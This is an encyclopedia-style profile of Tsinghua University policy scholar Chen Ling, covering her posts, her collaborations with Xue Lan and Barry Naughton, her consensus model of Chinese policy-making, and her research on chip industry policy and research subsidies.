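# Chen Ling (陈玲) of Tsinghua University: from industrial policy to AI governance

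## Career, posts and institutions

Chen Ling (陈玲) is a professor at the School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) of Tsinghua University in Beijing. She studies how the Chinese government makes decisions on science, technology and industry, including which ministries take part, how they bargain, and what local governments do with the result. In 2010, with her colleagues Zhao Jing and Xue Lan, she proposed the consensus model, in which Chinese policy-making is a search for a decision that all the competing agencies can accept. She later wrote two papers with the American economist Barry Naughton on China's political economy and its return to industrial policy for advanced technologies.

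Readers interested in Chinese AI policy will probably come across Chen through her papers with Naughton, which bear on how Beijing comes to back one technology over another, or through Xue Lan. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and has written with her since 2003. Chen has published less on AI itself than these connections might suggest. Tsinghua University's online list of her writings up to December 2023 contains 62 papers and book chapters, none with "artificial intelligence" in the title. It includes one article on algorithm governance and, since 2020, several works on ride-hailing platforms, digital trust and the digital economy.

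Two other scholars have the same or nearly the same name. Ling Chen of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies also writes on Chinese politics and political economy. She joined Johns Hopkins in 2015 after fellowships at Stanford and Harvard, according to Coursalytics' *Ling Chen*, a profile on a course-listing site. Western journals often put the given name first, so the Tsinghua professor can also appear as "Ling Chen", and the affiliation is then the safest way to tell them apart. The second namesake, who writes her name with the same two characters, teaches in Tsinghua's School of Journalism and Communication. Her fields are new media art, visual communication and the digitisation of cultural heritage. Her degrees, from the universities of Tsukuba and Tokyo, are in art and architecture, according to 研招网's *清华大学硕士研究生导师简介*, a profile on a Chinese site for graduate-school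 applicants.

### Industrial policy, the policy process and AI governance

Industrial policy means government measures that favour particular industries or economic activities to change what an economy produces. Offering chip makers cheap land and loans is an example, but cutting taxes for every company is too general to count. A research tax credit is a borderline case because it favours one activity over others, though firms in any industry may be able to claim it. Techno-industrial policy is narrower and targets particular advanced technologies and the industries built on them. Defenders argue that private firms invest too little in technologies whose benefits spill over to other firms or take many years to arrive. Critics reply that officials seldom know better than investors which technologies will succeed, and that subsidies attract lobbying.

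The policy process is how a government takes up a problem, bargains over it, makes a decision and carries it out. Scholars of the process ask first how a policy came about, and may not ask whether it was wise. Chen's cases include the approval of genetically modified rice, health-care reform, nuclear power and very large infrastructure projects. In China much of the bargaining takes place inside the state, between ministries and between the central and local governments, where outsiders see little of it. Leading small groups are important in this bargaining. They bring together the heads of several ministries or party organs to coordinate one policy area. Chen, who calls them "leadership small groups" in English titles, gave a conference paper in 2012 on the one for science and education.

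AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use AI. Examples include a statute on recommendation algorithms, a technical standard, a company's ethics committee and an agreement between states. It overlaps with industrial policy, because the same government may subsidise AI developers and set limits on their products. The study of the policy process applies to both, so a scholar who has worked out how ministries bargain over chips or nuclear reactors can ask the same questions about rules for algorithms: which agency took the matter up, who could block it, and who had to carry it out.

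### Education and posts

Chen took her doctorate at Tsinghua and has made her career there. SPPM's faculty list showed her as a professor in June 2026. *Chen Ling*, an undated Georgetown University profile, lists her older rank of associate professor and her title of vice director of the Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance (CIDEG), a Tsinghua research centre with close ties to SPPM. The profile dates from her time in Georgetown's Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues, where she belonged to the faculty research group on business and trade.

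The vice directorship may also be out of date. In April 2025 CIDEG listed her among its 19 part-time research fellows, giving her doctorate and her SPPM professorship but no office at the centre. Other entries in the list do mention offices, such as the deputy headship of a department in Hong Kong, so the omission suggests that she had given up the post by then, although the entries mostly describe the fellows' work elsewhere. Part-time status does not necessarily mean a distant connection, since three other members of SPPM's faculty, including her co-author Zhao Jing, also have it.

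Chen's earliest publications, from 2000 and 2001, deal with environmental trade barriers under the World Trade Organization and the links between technology and industry. In 2004 she wrote with Su Jun, now also a professor at SPPM, on how China's national science foundation distributes its money and on technology alliances in which the government takes part. Over the next two years she turned to policy-making as a subject in its own right. She and Xue reviewed Western scholarship on the Chinese policy process in 2005, and in 2006 she published her own framework, "The Bureaucratic System and Negotiation Network". A version of it appeared in the OECD's 2008 review of Chinese innovation policy. *Institutions, Elites and Consensus*, published by Tsinghua University Press in 2011, is the only one of the four books on her publication list that she wrote alone.

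Since 2020 she has written a larger share of her work for readers outside the university. She is the first-named author of the *Global Innovation Hubs Index*, a yearly ranking that appeared on the website of the journal *Nature* from 2020 to 2023. In 2022 she wrote an article for the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on drawing global resources into Chinese innovation. That year she also contributed to an assessment of scientific and technological capacity for the China Association for Science and Technology, and to two policy reports in a series from state-backed think tanks, one on access to scientific papers and the reform of academic publishing and the other on coordinating environmental policy.

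### CIDEG

CIDEG opened on 27 September 2005. According to Tsinghua University, it studies industrial development, environmental governance and institutional transition. It also provides graduate teaching, academic exchange and on-the-job training, runs forums and salons, and publishes translations, research volumes and a briefing series called *Decision Reference*. Its mix of fields suits Chen's interests, since industrial and environmental policy in China often involve the same ministries and local governments.

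SPPM founded the centre with the Toyota Motor Corporation. Liu reported for the university's news service, in *SPPM and Toyota Establish Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance*, that Toyota had agreed to pay six million yuan a year for five years. The agreement barred the company from taking any part in the centre's academic affairs. This restriction matters especially because the car industry is a main object of Chinese industrial policy. Chen gave a paper in 2010 on how local governments promote "new energy" cars, the Chinese term for electric and other alternative-fuel vehicles, and one of CIDEG's part-time fellows is secretary-general of China EV100, an electric-vehicle organisation. The public evidence for the restriction is the university's own account of the contract, which gives some assurance but is not an independent check. Toyota's support seems to have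 continued after the first five years, since the university was still thanking the company for its sponsorship some 19 years after the centre opened.

CIDEG began as a centre of SPPM. In 2006 the university formally made it a "university-level independent research institute", but it kept its office in the SPPM building and shares much of its staff with the school. The first chairman of its board, Chen Qingtai, was then dean of SPPM and a former deputy director of the Development Research Center of the State Council, the research arm of China's cabinet. Wu Jinglian, an economist from the same government centre, and Aoki Masahiko of Stanford shared the post of chief academic adviser. According to Li's *Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance Opened*, the Nobel laureate James Mirrlees spoke at the opening on energy and sustainable development.

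In October 2026, CIDEG's academic committee included the Japanese economist Hoshi Takeo, the political scientist Edward Steinfeld of Brown University, and both of Chen's main co-authors, Xue Lan and Barry Naughton of the University of California, San Diego. Her two most important collaborations therefore fall within one small institutional circle, though committee membership does not show that the centre paid for or commissioned any particular paper.

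### Xue Lan and twenty years of joint work

Xue Lan is the senior figure in that circle. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. Between 2000 and 2018 he was in turn associate dean, executive associate dean and dean of SPPM. According to his official biography, Schwarzman College's *薛 澜*, he is now dean of that college (Tsinghua's international graduate school) and a counsellor to the State Council. He also directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and chairs the national expert committee on the governance of "next generation" AI. He teaches and researches science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance.

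His first joint article with Chen, written with three other co-authors, appeared in an education journal in 2003. It examined how China could create world-class universities, using the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research institutions, as its reference. The 2005 review of Western scholarship came next. Tsinghua University then lists no joint publications for several years, followed by six papers in 2010. Two of these concern the place of China's chip industry in the international division of labour. One sets out the consensus model, and another follows the approval of genetically modified rice. The remaining two examine why local governments promote new industries and how institutional inertia distorts policies from above.

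Xue's name came first on their papers in 2003 and 2005, but Chen's came first on five of the six from 2010. Author order is only a rough guide to who did the work, but the change is consistent with Chen, the younger scholar, having started to choose the research questions herself.

The pair wrote about nuclear power in 2011 and published two articles in 2013, one on emerging industries around the world and one on the different roles of local governments. They wrote the chapter on China for an Oxford University Press volume on international development (2014) and returned to chips in 2016 with a comparison of American and Chinese innovation based on surveys of experts. After another gap, their joint papers resumed in 2020 with a new focus on the environment. They covered a law to protect the Yellow River basin, plastic waste in the sea and, in 2021, a market for "blue carbon", the carbon that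 coastal and marine ecosystems store.

Chen and Xue published three books in the same period, each with a third author. The 2021 book is about measuring global centres of science and technology, the 2022 book is about China's path to peak carbon emissions and carbon neutrality, and the 2023 book measures the industrial sustainability of cities in the Asia-Pacific region. Xue is a co-author of 17 of the 62 papers and chapters on Chen's list. Only one of the 17, the article on algorithm fairness and governance that they wrote with J. Sun, comes close to his present work on AI.

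### I-AIIG

I-AIIG, which Xue directs, works mainly on how states can cooperate on AI and what common rules they might accept. It holds an annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, publishes reports and runs competitions for students. In July 2026 I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance co-hosted an official side event at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. I-AIIG has close ties to SPPM, where Xue and Liang Zheng, a vice dean of I-AIIG, are both professors. Liang represented the institute at a series of lectures on AI ethics in August 2026.

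There is no confirmation that Chen holds a post at I-AIIG. She was not among the first eight names on its *Research Fellows* list in August 2026, which were Tang Jie, Zhu Jun, Xu Wei, Wang Yu, Shen Weixing, Meng Qingguo, Chen Qi and Zhou Bowen. Her entries at SPPM and CIDEG do not mention a position at the institute either. She is connected to it through Xue, her colleague at SPPM and co-author, but this is not evidence that she shares his posts or contributes to the advice of the national committee on AI governance, which he heads.

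## How Chinese industrial policy is made

In "The Bureaucratic System and Negotiation Network", Chen identified three types of Chinese policymaker: political authorities, technological bureaucrats and the social elite. Ahrens (2013), in *China's Industrial Policymaking Process*, specified who belongs to each type. The political authority is generally the State Council. The technological bureaucrats are ministry officials with a technical background, who write the detailed drafts. The social elite, which includes scientists, former officials and business people, advises these officials.

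China's ministries hold equal rank, so none can give another an order, and they have to negotiate. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance take part in most decisions. Other ministries join depending on the subject. In telecommunications, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did most of the drafting, working with the NDRC and the commission that supervises state-owned companies, and then led implementation.

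In the usual sequence Ahrens describes, ministries wrote the first draft, wherever the idea came from. The State Council's Legislative Affairs Office (part of the Ministry of Justice since 2018) then checked whether the draft was constitutional and well written, and whether enough other ministries supported it. Formal revision began only after this check, with more ministries and experts joining in. The State Council could approve most policies itself but had to send particularly important laws to the National People's Congress, the legislature. Because a draft needed other ministries' support, drafters had a reason to look for allies early, and reluctant ministries could ask for changes.

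Leading small groups help ministries to settle such disputes. The State Council forms them for highly important policies, such as the choice of a strategic industry. Some are standing bodies on subjects like climate change or food safety, while others deal with a single policy and may include the Communist Party and the military as well as the ministries. Chen's 2012 paper treats the group for science and education as a case of "informal coordination", and Tsinghua University lists a 2015 chapter by her on how the top-level groups work and have changed. A premier or vice-premier who leads a group can impose a settlement, but a ministry official, who according to Ahrens often takes the chair, has to persuade colleagues of the same rank.

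### The consensus model

In 2010 Chen, Zhao Jing and Xue Lan published an article in the journal *Management World* on how this bargaining ends. Its title asks whether policy-making during China's economic transition is a "competitive selection" or a "compromise". Officials make a competitive selection when they compare rival proposals and adopt the best one, and a compromise when they combine parts of several proposals until no important agency objects. Under the consensus model, Chinese policy-making is closer to compromise, so a proposal can succeed even if no agency thinks it is the best available.

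Consensus here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. The agencies may still disagree about the policy's purpose, and the wider public need not have agreed to anything. The agreement can also be shallow. Ahrens notes that Chinese legislation is often vague and that the responsible ministries then write the lower-level rules, so a ministry can accept wording it dislikes and expect to interpret it later. Chen set out the framework at greater length in her 2011 book, *Institutions, Elites and Consensus*.

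Health-care reform shows how the model works. Four months before the article appeared, the same three authors gave a conference paper on the reform, "Pick-winner or Mixed together?", which addressed much the same question. By the mid-2000s China's leaders accepted that medical care had become too expensive for many families, but the ministries disagreed about the remedy. The Ministry of Health wanted the state to fund public hospitals and clinics directly. The labour ministry, which ran health insurance in the cities, preferred to put the money into insurance.

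In 2006 the State Council set up a coordinating group of more than ten ministries, led by the NDRC and the Ministry of Health. The group asked universities and international organisations for complete reform plans in 2007, and the government published a draft for comment in October 2008. The final plan of April 2009 expanded insurance and increased state funding for public clinics, so both ministries could accept it.

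Outside experts had an unusually large part in this reform. Wang Shaoguang and Fan Peng's study of it, *政策研究群体与政策制定*, found that research groups no longer depended on the favour of a single leader or department to be heard. The groups also dealt extensively with one another and with other participants, which Wang and Fan judged to have improved the quality and efficiency of decisions. Their findings support Chen's inclusion of a social elite among the policymakers. They are weaker evidence that consensus was the deciding force, because a planner acting alone might also have concluded that China needed both more insurance and better clinics. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which provisions the ministries traded during the drafting.

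### Fragmented authoritarianism

The older theory of policy bargaining in China is "fragmented authoritarianism", which the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed in the 1980s from studies of energy policy. They argued that authority below the top of the Chinese state is so divided that agencies can block or dilute policies. Andrew Mertha extended the theory in 2009 to include journalists, activists and other outsiders who exploit these divisions. Ma (2017), in *Guardians and Gridlocks*, added a reason a ruler might want a divided bureaucracy. When many agencies control resources, their decisions are harder for the ruler to overturn, which makes the ruler's promises to share power with other members of the elite more believable.

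Like fragmented authoritarianism, Chen's consensus model starts from divisions between agencies. Fragmented authoritarianism explains delays and policies that achieve little well, but it is less able to explain the large programmes that China does adopt. Chen's model describes how divided agencies could agree on them. The two theories are hard to tell apart in practice, because a diluted policy is often the one that every agency can accept. They differ most clearly when a powerful ministry objects, which would lead to a stalemate under Lieberthal and Oksenberg's theory and a revised draft under Chen's.

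In a short statement on governance, Fan also described China's decision-making as "consensus-type" and saw it as a mixture of revolutionary tradition, Western learning and adaptation to present needs. He considered it a strength of the political system, though an imperfect one. One can accept Chen's model without sharing Fan's approval, because agencies can reach a consensus on a bad policy, especially if the people it will hurt are left out of the negotiations.

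### The return to techno-industrial policy

Chen's best-known paper in English, *An institutionalized policy-making mechanism* (Chen and Naughton, 2016), argues that Chinese technology policy shifted dramatically in 2003, when the government returned to direct intervention in particular industries. The change came in two waves. A 2011 conference paper by Chen and Naughton traces it from "indigenous innovation" to "strategic emerging industries".

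The first wave centred on a plan for science and technology covering 2006 to 2020. According to Ahrens, a group of distinguished scientists proposed the plan and the State Council accepted the idea in 2003. A leading small group then spent two years on research, public consultation and drafting, and the State Council approved the plan in December 2005. It was the first such programme to emphasise indigenous innovation, meaning technology that China develops for itself, and it funded sixteen "megaprojects", according to Naughton in *The Turning Point*, a chapter of his 2021 book on Chinese industrial policy. *China's Drive for 'Indigenous Innovation'*, a report written from the viewpoint of foreign business, concludes that officials prevailed over the scientists and that there was no consensus on how to implement the plan.

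The second wave followed the financial crisis of 2008. Beijing began work on the strategic emerging industries policy in November 2009 and settled it in October 2010, choosing seven fields that included biotechnology and new-energy vehicles. The process took less than a year, while the science plan had taken more than two. Naughton (2021) writes in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978 to 2020* that policymakers grew more confident in their new path because of the crisis, during which China greatly increased government intervention as part of its stimulus.

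Naughton's book dates the new industrial policy from 2006, three years later than his paper with Chen does, and describes direct intervention as having dwindled to almost nothing between 1998 and 2005. The two dates mark different stages of the same change. Wen Jiabao began the turn soon after he became premier in 2003, according to a summary of the chapter *China's Turning Point*, and the government first made it formal policy in 2006. Someone looking only at spending would probably choose the later date, but Chen is interested in the process, so she starts from when the drafting began.

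Chen and Naughton call the process "institutionalized" because it has acquired a regular structure, which they describe in a general four-phase model. In the Wen years, for example, the NDRC, created in its present form in 2003, was responsible for drafting industrial policies and coordinating them among ministries. The science ministry drafted technology policies in consultation with scientists. The top leadership issued the directives that started the work and made the final decisions.

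Chen and Naughton found that, in this case, the structured policy process made it easier to move to a much more interventionist policy. Regular procedures gave the supporters of intervention a way to turn a general ambition into programmes with budgets. The finding also corrects accounts in which Chinese policy changes only when a leader changes his mind.

But procedure alone does not explain why intervention won. Heilmann and Shih, in *The Rise of Industrial Policy in China, 1978-2012*, give more weight to a group of advocates who had learned from Japan's industrial policy. During the 1990s this group ran large research projects, drafted programmes and built a wider coalition, and its ideas came to dominate the highest policy-making bodies under Wen and the party leader Hu Jintao. The two explanations are compatible, since Heilmann and Shih explain where the ideas came from and Chen and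 Naughton explain how the state turned them into policy.

In "A Dynamic China Model" (2017), Chen and Naughton argue that China's economy and politics evolve together. In their view, no fixed "China model" lasted through the whole reform period, because economic change gave leaders new problems and their responses changed the economy again. Naughton's later history gives several examples. Leaders in the 1990s and early 2000s were occupied with building market institutions and joining the World Trade Organization. Once that work was largely done, they could turn to the next phase of growth, and when growth slowed they intervened more in search of "new growth drivers". From about 2015 the economic promise of AI and big data raised their ambitions further. Co-evolution describes this history well, but the idea is so general that almost any sequence of events would fit it. The 2016 paper makes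 the more testable claim, because one can check a policy's drafting history against the paper's four phases.

### Local governments and nuclear power

Local governments issued 80% of China's industrial policies between 2000 and 2022, and the central government issued 13%, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a study from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, that covers nearly all public policy documents from the period. These shares don't measure the policies' importance, and the central government's main role was to set the agenda, but a theory limited to the State Council would still leave out most of the activity.

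Chen, Lin and Xue examined this local activity in a 2010 article on the "dual incentives" that lead local governments to promote new industries. Research on Chinese local government commonly emphasises two rewards, revenue for the locality and promotion for its officials. A new industry can bring both, because it may generate future taxes and lets a mayor show superiors that the city is following national priorities. They applied the dual-incentives model to new-energy cars, where a local government can support a manufacturer and buy its vehicles for public fleets.

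If every city faces the same two incentives, many may promote the same industry. This tendency seems to have limits, because the Stanford figures show that cities tend to support industries in which they already have an advantage. Local governments also differ in how they understand their role, a subject Zhao, Chen and Xue examined in a 2013 article. The dual-incentives model is therefore better at explaining why local officials respond so eagerly to a national priority than at predicting which of them will succeed.

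Chen found loose implementation even in nuclear power, where one would expect tighter central control because the companies belong to the state and the safety risks are high. In 2011 she and Xue wrote of a "soft implementation constraint" and "political gaming" in the sector. The first phrase recalls the economist János Kornai's "soft budget constraint", which describes state firms that overspend because they expect the government to rescue them. By analogy, an implementation constraint is soft when agencies or companies can depart from a policy with little penalty.

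A year later Cheryl Chi and Chen examined why practices in the nuclear sector diverged. In 2006 China had chosen an American reactor as the basis for a more standard design, but by 2012 it was also operating or building French, Russian, Canadian and Chinese reactors. Several state-owned groups were involved, each with its own experience and foreign partners, so state ownership did not make the industry uniform.

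### Command and consensus

Wei Chen and Shiping Tang (2025) give coordination from above a much larger role. In *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, they compare high-speed rail, which they count as a success, with petrol cars, which they count as a failure. They argue that industrial policy can succeed only if a powerful "pilot agency" coordinates it. For the railways, that agency was the Ministry of Railways. In 2005 the ministry merged 41 local railway bureaus into 18 and took back their right to buy trains, so that foreign manufacturers faced a single customer. It admitted only joint ventures with Chinese firms and refused to pay if the technology transfer failed. In the resulting deal with Siemens, the price of a train fell from 350 million to 250 million yuan and the fee for technology transfer from 390 million to 80 million euros.

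The ministry relied less on commands when dealing with local governments. It offered to build railways first for those that paid first, and provinces and cities helped to fund 158 projects involving more than 1.4 trillion yuan of investment. This fits the idea of dual incentives well, because local leaders wanted the growth a railway would bring and wanted it before their rivals got it. The car industry had no comparable agency, and ministries, industry associations and local governments shared responsibility for it.

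The comparison is awkward for Chen's account because the car industry looks more like her negotiation network than the railways do. This suggests that agencies may reach a consensus on a policy and still fail to make it work. The railways also show that a strong ministry sometimes doesn't need wide agreement, since the railway ministry promoted high-speed projects between 1995 and 2003 without the central leadership's support. Chen's model fits best where a policy requires several ministries to contribute money or authority.

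But two cases are too few to show that a pilot agency is always necessary. The Ministry of Railways controlled almost all the demand for trains, whereas no ministry could have controlled the demand for cars. The NDRC, which Wei Chen and Tang name as China's general pilot agency, issued a development policy for the car industry in 2004, so having such an agency was evidently not enough. They also list BYD, the electric-car maker, among China's world-leading companies. Testing their theory fully would require explaining how electric cars succeeded in an industry where Wei Chen and Tang found coordination so poor.

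### Policy-making under Xi Jinping

Chen based most of her account on the years before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. Since then, power has shifted towards the central government. The Stanford study found stronger top-down influence on local policies from 2013, and RAND, an American research organisation, describes techno-industrial policy under Xi as more centralised and more closely tied to security and finance. Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2023) argue that since the mid-2000s China has been building a planning mechanism, and that the mechanism's ultimate purpose has changed from economics to security. The growth of planning continues what Chen and Naughton described in 2016. The move towards security probably leaves less room for bargaining, because a ministry can more easily contest an economic forecast than a leader's judgement about national security.

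In *How Government Intervention is Transforming China's Industrial Economy*, Naughton (2024) reports that industrial policy has grown dramatically in ambition, scope and resources since 2020. The government also sorts industries by their stage of development. In *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026) explain that "future industries" are strategic high-tech fields with immature markets, which become "emerging industries" once the science leads to products that companies can sell. These categories are a further sign that the policy process is institutionalized, and they can make the centre's priorities clearer to local officials.

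Xue and Zhao, two of the three scholars who developed the consensus model, describe a different order of events in *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation* (2018). They argue that Chinese leaders under public pressure often decide quickly, skip much of the usual comparison of options and issue a policy with vague details. Lower governments then work out those details with the people affected. Xue and Zhao's main case is the reform of property rights in coal mines. Bargaining still takes place, but much of it comes after the decision, when local officials can adjust the policy but have less power to stop it.

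Chen's work on local incentives and loose implementation fits this pattern better than the original consensus model does. Her account of drafting may still hold for policies that need several ministries to cooperate, though this has become harder to check. In early 2023 China established a Central Commission for Science and Technology. Such commissions usually bring together senior officials from different ministries, but this one's exact membership was still unknown when the Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* discussed it, so outsiders could not tell which ministries were represented or how they bargained.

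## Whether industrial policy works: chips, research subsidies and innovation rankings

A policy that every ministry agrees on can still waste money. Chen has studied the results of industrial policy mainly in the chip industry, with Xue, and in the research budgets of companies listed on China's stock exchanges, with Yang Wenhui. The chip industry is more closely tied to AI, because developers need large numbers of advanced processors to train and run their models.

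### China's place in chip production

Chen and Xue presented *China's High-tech Industry in the International Division of Labor* at a Beijing conference in October 2009 and published it in Chinese the next year. They asked how significant the rapid growth of China's chip output was. Sales had risen from 18.6 billion yuan in 2000 to about 125 billion in 2007, more than 30% a year. The growth followed a policy known as Document No. 18, which opened the industry to foreign capital.

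Chip production has three stages. Design companies draw up the circuits, manufacturers make them on silicon, and packaging and testing companies encase the chips and check them. Design adds the most value and depends on scarce expertise, while packaging adds the least and depends on cheap labour. Chen and Xue put the ratio of design to manufacturing to packaging at 3:4:3 worldwide and 2:3:5 in China. They also looked at who owned the leading companies at each stage and where the technology came from.

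| Stage | Share of Chinese chip sales, 2007 | Local companies in China's top ten, 2008 | Their share of top-ten revenue | Main source of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 19% | 9 | 97% | Developed in China |
| Manufacturing | 31% | 8 | 65% | Foreign licences and equipment |
| Packaging and testing | 50% | 2 | 14% | Foreign parent companies |

Chen and Xue used "local" in an unusual sense. They counted SMIC, China's best-known chip manufacturer, as local although much of its money came from abroad, because its investors wanted a financial return and left the technology to the managers. By contrast, a branch of a multinational has to follow its parent's plans, and the parent can close it at any time. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC quickly cut production at its Chinese factories. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the manufacturing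 stage look more independent than it was, since SMIC licensed its most advanced process from IBM.

Chen and Xue concluded that China stood at the low end of the chip industry and that the industry's three stages there were only weakly linked. Chinese factories exported almost four-fifths of the chips they sold, while the country imported 80% of the chips it used. The Chinese version of the paper adds that these weak links left the industry unable to upgrade as a whole. Design was the most promising stage, because foreign companies would not hand over their designs and Chinese companies had to develop their own. Yet the ten largest Chinese design companies together sold only about as much in 2008 as the world's ninth-largest design company.

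Chen and Xue named government support as one of the conditions for moving up the value chain. Their example was Vimicro, which returning scholars founded in Beijing in 1999. It received about 68 million yuan from ministries and local governments, roughly a tenth of its research investment. But demand for Chinese-made phones was rising in the same years, and research institutes had been building up expertise for much longer, so one successful company can't show which of these mattered most.

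A second article, *Global Production Network and the Upgrading of China's Integrated Circuit Industry* (2010), goes further by questioning the "East Asia model", in which a country starts with simple work such as packaging and climbs gradually towards design. Chen and Xue argued that this model might no longer apply and that high-technology industries could upgrade through "parallel evolution". The phrase suggests that several stages can advance at once, which would give a government less reason to wait for its factories to mature before it supports designers.

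### Asking the experts

Sales figures are a poor measure of how advanced a country's chips are, so Chen and Xue joined Anderson, Naughton and other researchers in San Diego and Beijing to survey people in the industry. *Measuring the U.S.-China Innovation Gap* (2013) reports the responses of 68 chip-design experts in the United States and 83 in China, who rated the leading design teams in their own country.

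The two groups might have had different ideas of what counts as "innovative", so the researchers asked everyone to rate two imaginary teams and used the answers to put both groups on one scale. This widened the gap. Before the correction, 85% of the Chinese experts called their country's leading teams "slightly" or "somewhat" innovative. After it, 65% of the Chinese ratings fell into the bottom two of five levels.

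On average, the Chinese experts thought their leading teams needed 40 months to reach the technology of 2013, and 55 months to catch up with the frontier as it advanced. The usual estimate at the time was a gap of about two years. These averages are probably still too optimistic as a summary of expert opinion, because they exclude the 21% who said China would never catch up.

The response rate was only about 4%. Only 23 of the Chinese answers came through the emailed survey, and the researchers gathered others at industry conferences, where they were likely to meet the more active companies. Of the Chinese experts, 95% said industrial policy helped innovation in the leading teams, and 52% saw a large positive effect. They knew the industry well, but many may have worked for companies that benefited from the policy. They also named poor intellectual property and a shortage of qualified people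 among the largest obstacles, which subsidies can't fix quickly. Xue, Chen and two co-authors published a Chinese article on the same comparison in 2016, probably using this survey.

### Research subsidies

Chen and Yang used data on listed companies from 2010 to 2012 to try to separate the effect of a subsidy from everything else that happens to a company, which expert opinion can't do. A subsidy may lead a company to spend more of its own money on research, for example by making a doubtful project worth trying. It may also replace money the company would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out.

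In *Do Government Subsidies Stimulate Enterprises' Innovation?* (2016), Chen and Yang found that subsidised companies spent on average 21.43 million yuan more of their own money on research than companies without a subsidy. The subsidies went mainly to domestic companies that had many employees, had recently listed on the stock market, had more freedom in management and already did research. Such companies might well have spent more on research anyway. Chen and Yang therefore used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each company was to receive a subsidy, based on its known characteristics, and then compares recipients with similar companies that received none.

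Matching can account only for characteristics that appear in the data. A company with a promising new product might apply for a subsidy and raise its own budget for the same reason, and matching would then overstate the subsidy's effect. The result also concerns spending, not innovation. In *R&D Subsidies, Innovation and Technological Progress*, Luan and Luo (2017) applied the same method to companies in Shanghai from 2008 to 2014. They found that subsidies had no significant effect on patent applications or productivity at state-owned companies. Subsidized private companies applied for more patents, but their productivity fell.

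### Tax relief for research

Tax relief leaves the choice of project to the company. Suppose a company pays 25% tax on its profits and spends 100 yuan on research. Deducting the 100 yuan like any other cost saves it 25 yuan in tax, so the research costs it 75 yuan after tax. If the law lets it deduct 150 yuan instead, it saves 37.5 yuan and the cost falls to 62.5 yuan. A tax credit of 12.5 yuan, which is subtracted from the tax bill, would have the same effect as the extra deduction.

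The benefit depends on the company's tax rate and taxable profit. China taxes certified high-tech companies at only 15%, according to *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy*, a review by the economists Branstetter of Carnegie Mellon and Li of ShanghaiTech University. At that rate the extra deduction is worth 7.5 yuan, and a company with no taxable profit gets nothing from it that year.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *R&D tax credits and firm innovation*, examined which companies obtain the relief, again using listed companies from 2010 to 2012. Companies were more likely to receive it where the local government was transparent, markets were well developed and local industrial policies favoured it. Weak local finances hindered the policy. Since Beijing generally sets tax incentives, these differences suggest that local officials carry them out differently, and a city short of revenue has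 a reason to be less generous. This fits Chen's earlier work on loose implementation.

Companies can also make ordinary expenses look like research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a policy that gives large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passes a threshold. Reported research rose significantly, but they estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled expenses, and that doubling real research raised productivity by 9%. In the published version, they judged the programme worthwhile, but only because research at one company modestly benefits others. Any study that relies on reported spending, including Chen and Yang's work on subsidies, may count relabelled expenses as research.

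### More research, little extra productivity

Branstetter and Li are more sceptical about Chinese industrial policy than Chen. They cite their study, written with a third economist, Ren, of listed companies from 2007 to 2018, which includes the three years Chen and Yang examined. They found that less productive companies received more subsidies, and that productivity then grew more slowly at the subsidised companies. Subsidies meant for research and innovation did no better.

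This is compatible with Chen and Yang's result, as Branstetter and Li's own work on "Made in China 2025", the manufacturing plan that Beijing launched in 2015, shows. Companies in the targeted industries received more innovation subsidies and spent a larger share of their revenue on research, but there was little statistical evidence that they became more productive, more profitable or more inventive as measured by patents. The subsidies seem to have increased research activity, as Chen and Yang found, but to have done little to improve its results. However, research can take many years to pay off, and studies of this kind may end too early to detect the benefits.

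The results also depend on the method. Branstetter and Li describe several studies of Innofund, a state programme for small technology companies. Researchers who used matching, as Chen and Yang did, found that funded companies had more patents, exports and sales of new products. Others compared applicants in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district that scored just above and just below the funding line, and found no gain in patents, survival or venture funding. The second method is usually more convincing because companies near the line should be alike even in ways that no database records, but the Zhongguancun comparison covers only one district and provides little evidence about companies far from the line. The Zhongguancun researchers also found that some companies had received grants despite scoring below the standard.

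Subsidies can also hurt companies that don't receive them. Another study in the review found that from 1998 to 2007, subsidies raised the productivity of recipients but lowered that of other companies in the same cluster, and the harm tended to outweigh the gain. Comparing recipients with non-recipients misses this loss and can even count it as a benefit of the policy.

### A "quasi-market role" for government

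In 2022 Chen and B. Chulu published an article in *Third World Quarterly* on the "complementary institutions" of industrial policy. The article proposes "a quasi-market role of government". Economists generally use "quasi-market" for an arrangement in which the state provides the money but suppliers must compete for it. In industrial policy, the term suggests a government that builds up demand and sets the terms of competition without choosing the winning company. The title links the idea to an "evolutionary China Model", which recalls Chen's 2017 paper with Naughton.

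This kind of role would fall between the two positions in China's best-known debate on industrial policy, which Nancy Yu (2024) recounts in *Debating China's Industrial Policy*. In 2016 the economist Justin Lin argued at Peking University that the state has to share the risk of innovation, because a pioneer bears the whole cost of failure while imitators take much of the reward of success. His opponent, Zhang Weiying, called industrial policy a planned economy in disguise and replied that nobody can foresee which technologies will matter. A quasi-market partly meets Zhang's objection because officials no longer need to know which company is best, though they still have to choose the industry.

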